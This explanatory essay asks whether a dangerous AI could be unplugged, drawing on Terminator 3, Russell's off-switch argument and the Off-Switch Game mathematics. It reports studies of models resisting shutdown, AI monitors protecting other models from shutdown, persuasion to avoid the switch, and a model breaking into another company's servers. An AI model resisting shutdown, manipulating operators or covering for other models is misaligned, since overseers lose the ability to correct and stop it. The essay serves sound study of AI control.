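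Storytellers also have different aims from forecasters. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. An author must also choose every detail, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes or admit to not knowing. If a story has five independent details, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 3 per cent. The ending of *Terminator 3* fits this criticism well, since Mostow wanted a surprise and may have had a version with a core in reserve.

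Yudkowsky anticipates and rejects the defense that people who cite such a scene are only illustrating a possibility. He thinks they treat a film they don't believe as "an illustrative historical case", as though its events had happened on another planet. He admits to doing something similar. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, he protested that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel seemed weak only because the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character didn't exist.

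The reply works if the person making it has evidence besides the film. *Terminator 3* also depicts time travel, and that isn't evidence that time travel is possible. The scene can help someone picture software with no single plug, but the evidence that such software can exist comes from GameOver Zeus and Conficker.

Yudkowsky argues that whoever sets the terms of a debate nearly controls its outcome, and that starting from a film means starting with the questions it raises. The system core scene makes people ask where the software is and how many machines it runs on. Researchers who doubt the unplugging claim often worry more about whether anyone would decide to unplug the AI, and whether it would try to stop them.

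### What the films get wrong

No AI researcher seems to have published a discussion of this scene. McInnes, who used it to make a point about military AI, is an air force officer. The closest match is a video, Penguin's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Breaks Down Artificial Intelligence in Films & TV*, in which Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comments on *Terminator 2*. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) uses a different film, comparing today's models with HAL 9000, the computer that an astronaut manages to shut down in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

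Researchers have said much more about killer AI in films generally. Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists three misconceptions behind news stories illustrated with armed robots:

- **Consciousness.** A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.
- **Evil.** People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood. The institute's worry is a very competent AI whose goals differ from ours.
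- **Robots.** An AI could do great harm with only an internet connection, for example by paying or manipulating people to act for it.

The Skynet of the earlier films combines all three. The ending of *Terminator 3* does better because its Skynet needs no body. John says that Skynet became self-aware, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that, since Conficker was hard to remove without being aware of anything.

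Russell made the same complaint in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, where he called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), which reviews experiments in which AI agents tried to avoid shutdown, concludes that these results don't mean current systems want to survive, and that safety work needn't assume AI is hostile. The films may also make people worry too little. In August 2026 Air Mail suggested that few people had listened to Russell's warnings because Hollywood had lulled them into thinking of runaway AI as science fiction.

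Skynet's military origins are more realistic than its hatred of humanity. The Future of Life Institute expects the makers of autonomous weapons to design them to be extremely difficult to turn off, so that an enemy can't disable them. If so, people might deliberately build a military AI without a usable off switch.

### The coffee robot

The idea of unplugging a dangerous machine is older than the films. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

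Russell's objection starts with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so disabling its off switch makes it more likely to succeed. Nearly any goal would give a machine the same reason to disable its switch, even if it didn't fear death or dislike anyone. The argument applies equally to a robot in one room and software on a million computers. Russell thinks people who say "switch them off" talk as if superintelligent machines were "too stupid to think of that possibility".

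The argument shows that a machine with a single goal has an incentive to resist shutdown, but not how strong that incentive would be in a machine with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may also care about people's wishes, and resisting shutdown would go against them. A request to shut down is also informative, because people are more likely to make one when something is going wrong.

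### The Off-Switch Game

Russell and three colleagues had already turned that last idea into a mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine designed to do whatever is best for a particular person but unsure what that is. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or press the off switch.

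Suppose the action is worth +10 or −6 to the person, with equal chance. The machine doesn't know which, but the person does.

- Acting without asking is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting the person decide is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The machine does best by leaving its off switch alone. Half the time, the person prevents a loss of 6, so deferring gains the machine 3 on average.

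The gain from deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it gives the good outcome a probability of *p*, acting is worth 16*p* − 6 and deferring to an informed person is worth 10*p*. As long as acting is better than switching off, deferring is worth 6(1 − *p*) more than acting. When *p* is 1, both choices are worth 10 and the gain is zero. A machine that is certain the action is bad also gains nothing by deferring, since it can switch itself off and get the same 0.

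People also make mistakes. If the person in the original example chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 3, which is still better than acting. If the person chooses wrongly half the time, deferring is worth only 1, and the machine does better by bypassing the switch. The table gives the human error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an informed person | Gain from deferring | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
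|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 0.6 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A machine that is 99 per cent sure it is right should accept an off switch only if the person holding it makes the wrong choice less than about once in 166 times. If the machine is certain, any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes that is sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a machine that is confident and wrong would have the same reason to disable the switch.

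In the table, people are equally likely to err whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little depends on the choice, and get the same pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error.

The model suggests that designers should build machines that are unsure of their goals, though a machine that is too unsure is not much use. The model assumes that the machine is trying to help and can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it had another source of information, the machine might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person can see everything relevant, and finds that even a helpful machine working for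 a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown.

### Persuasion, dependence and late detection

An AI wouldn't need to disable the switch if it could talk people out of using it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, was asked in a 60 Minutes interview why people couldn't just turn a malevolent system off. He replied that such systems would be able to manipulate people, having learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli (Fortune, 2023). The summary of One Decision's podcast interview with Hinton, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), goes further and describes AI as something people can no longer simply switch off. That was too strong as a general statement, since OpenAI did shut down its research model a year later. But Williams reports Hinton's more modest warning that AI will keep getting better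 at persuasion and people may not be ready for it.

Persuasion also undermines the Off-Switch Game, where the person's choice is useful because the person knows something the machine doesn't. If the machine controls what the person believes, it learns little from whether they press the switch. Brookings notes that Skynet, too, manipulates and blackmails people. In *Terminator 3*, Skynet tricks the military into connecting it, so the people who could have stopped it have already given it what it needed by the time John looks for a core.

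People might also hesitate to unplug an AI because they depend on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust AI or fear falling behind competitors. The decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can effectively oversee them. The power switch still works, but using it means stopping services that people no longer know how to run without AI. Vermeer found the same difficulty with shutting down the internet.

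Finally, people can't switch off an AI in time if they don't notice a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its AI monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only 8 every time. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, which didn't happen in June.

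According to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), researchers at two University of California campuses warned that AI systems used to monitor other AI might be reluctant to report failures or recommend a shutdown. The researchers gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven took steps to protect the other model. The scenarios were staged, so they don't show how often a working monitor would protect another model.

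### Do current models resist shutdown?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. Seven models failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of shutdown requests, depending on the set of software tasks, and the worst result for any one model was 11.7 per cent.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Some models carried on even after checking that the request was genuine, often to finish the task. Others treated the request as suspicious, which is sometimes a good reason to ignore it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. A model that stops whenever any text tells it to is easy for anyone to shut down, including strangers.

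Thorstad examines an earlier experiment by Palisade Research, in which the three most capable of 13 models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time while solving maths problems. He replies that continuing to solve the problems would have harmed no one, and that clear instructions to allow shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in two of the three models. A Google DeepMind team eliminated resistance entirely in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that they would resist if continuing would cause a catastrophe and people had clearly told them to stop.

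No experiment has settled whether we could just unplug a dangerous AI. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and they warn that a model that picked up harmful goals in training might resist more. Under their method, a model would also get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They gave self-preservation the same rating. They rated autonomous replication, which matters most to the no-core argument, only "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues say are already a generation behind.

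### The case for calm

Some researchers think the comparison is a distraction. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that takeover stories misunderstand AI, because evolution gave humans both intelligence and a drive to survive and dominate, but engineers can build the first without the second. This is a good answer to fears of a Skynet that hates humanity, but a weaker one to Russell, whose coffee robot has no survival instinct and resists being unplugged only because it has a job to do. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, objected to "doomerism" on a panel with Hinton in August 2026, but KQ2 reports that she was no happier with "total utopian talk".

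In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone let it make consequential decisions, and that one that followed its instructions without common sense would fail early. They also think people can keep control through ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

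On this view, the least believable part of *Terminator 3* is General Brewster connecting an untested system to the nuclear arsenal because a superior is pressing him. But organisations sometimes take risks under pressure, and AI has spread quickly by some measures. Kellman and Bahr cite a Stanford study that found nearly 53 per cent of the world's population took up generative AI within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that using a chatbot is very different from putting one in charge of a power station.

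The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for them. It happened during testing, when they expect people to discover that a system is unreliable. OpenAI did eventually shut the model down, much as they would predict, but by then its agents had already run code on another company's servers.
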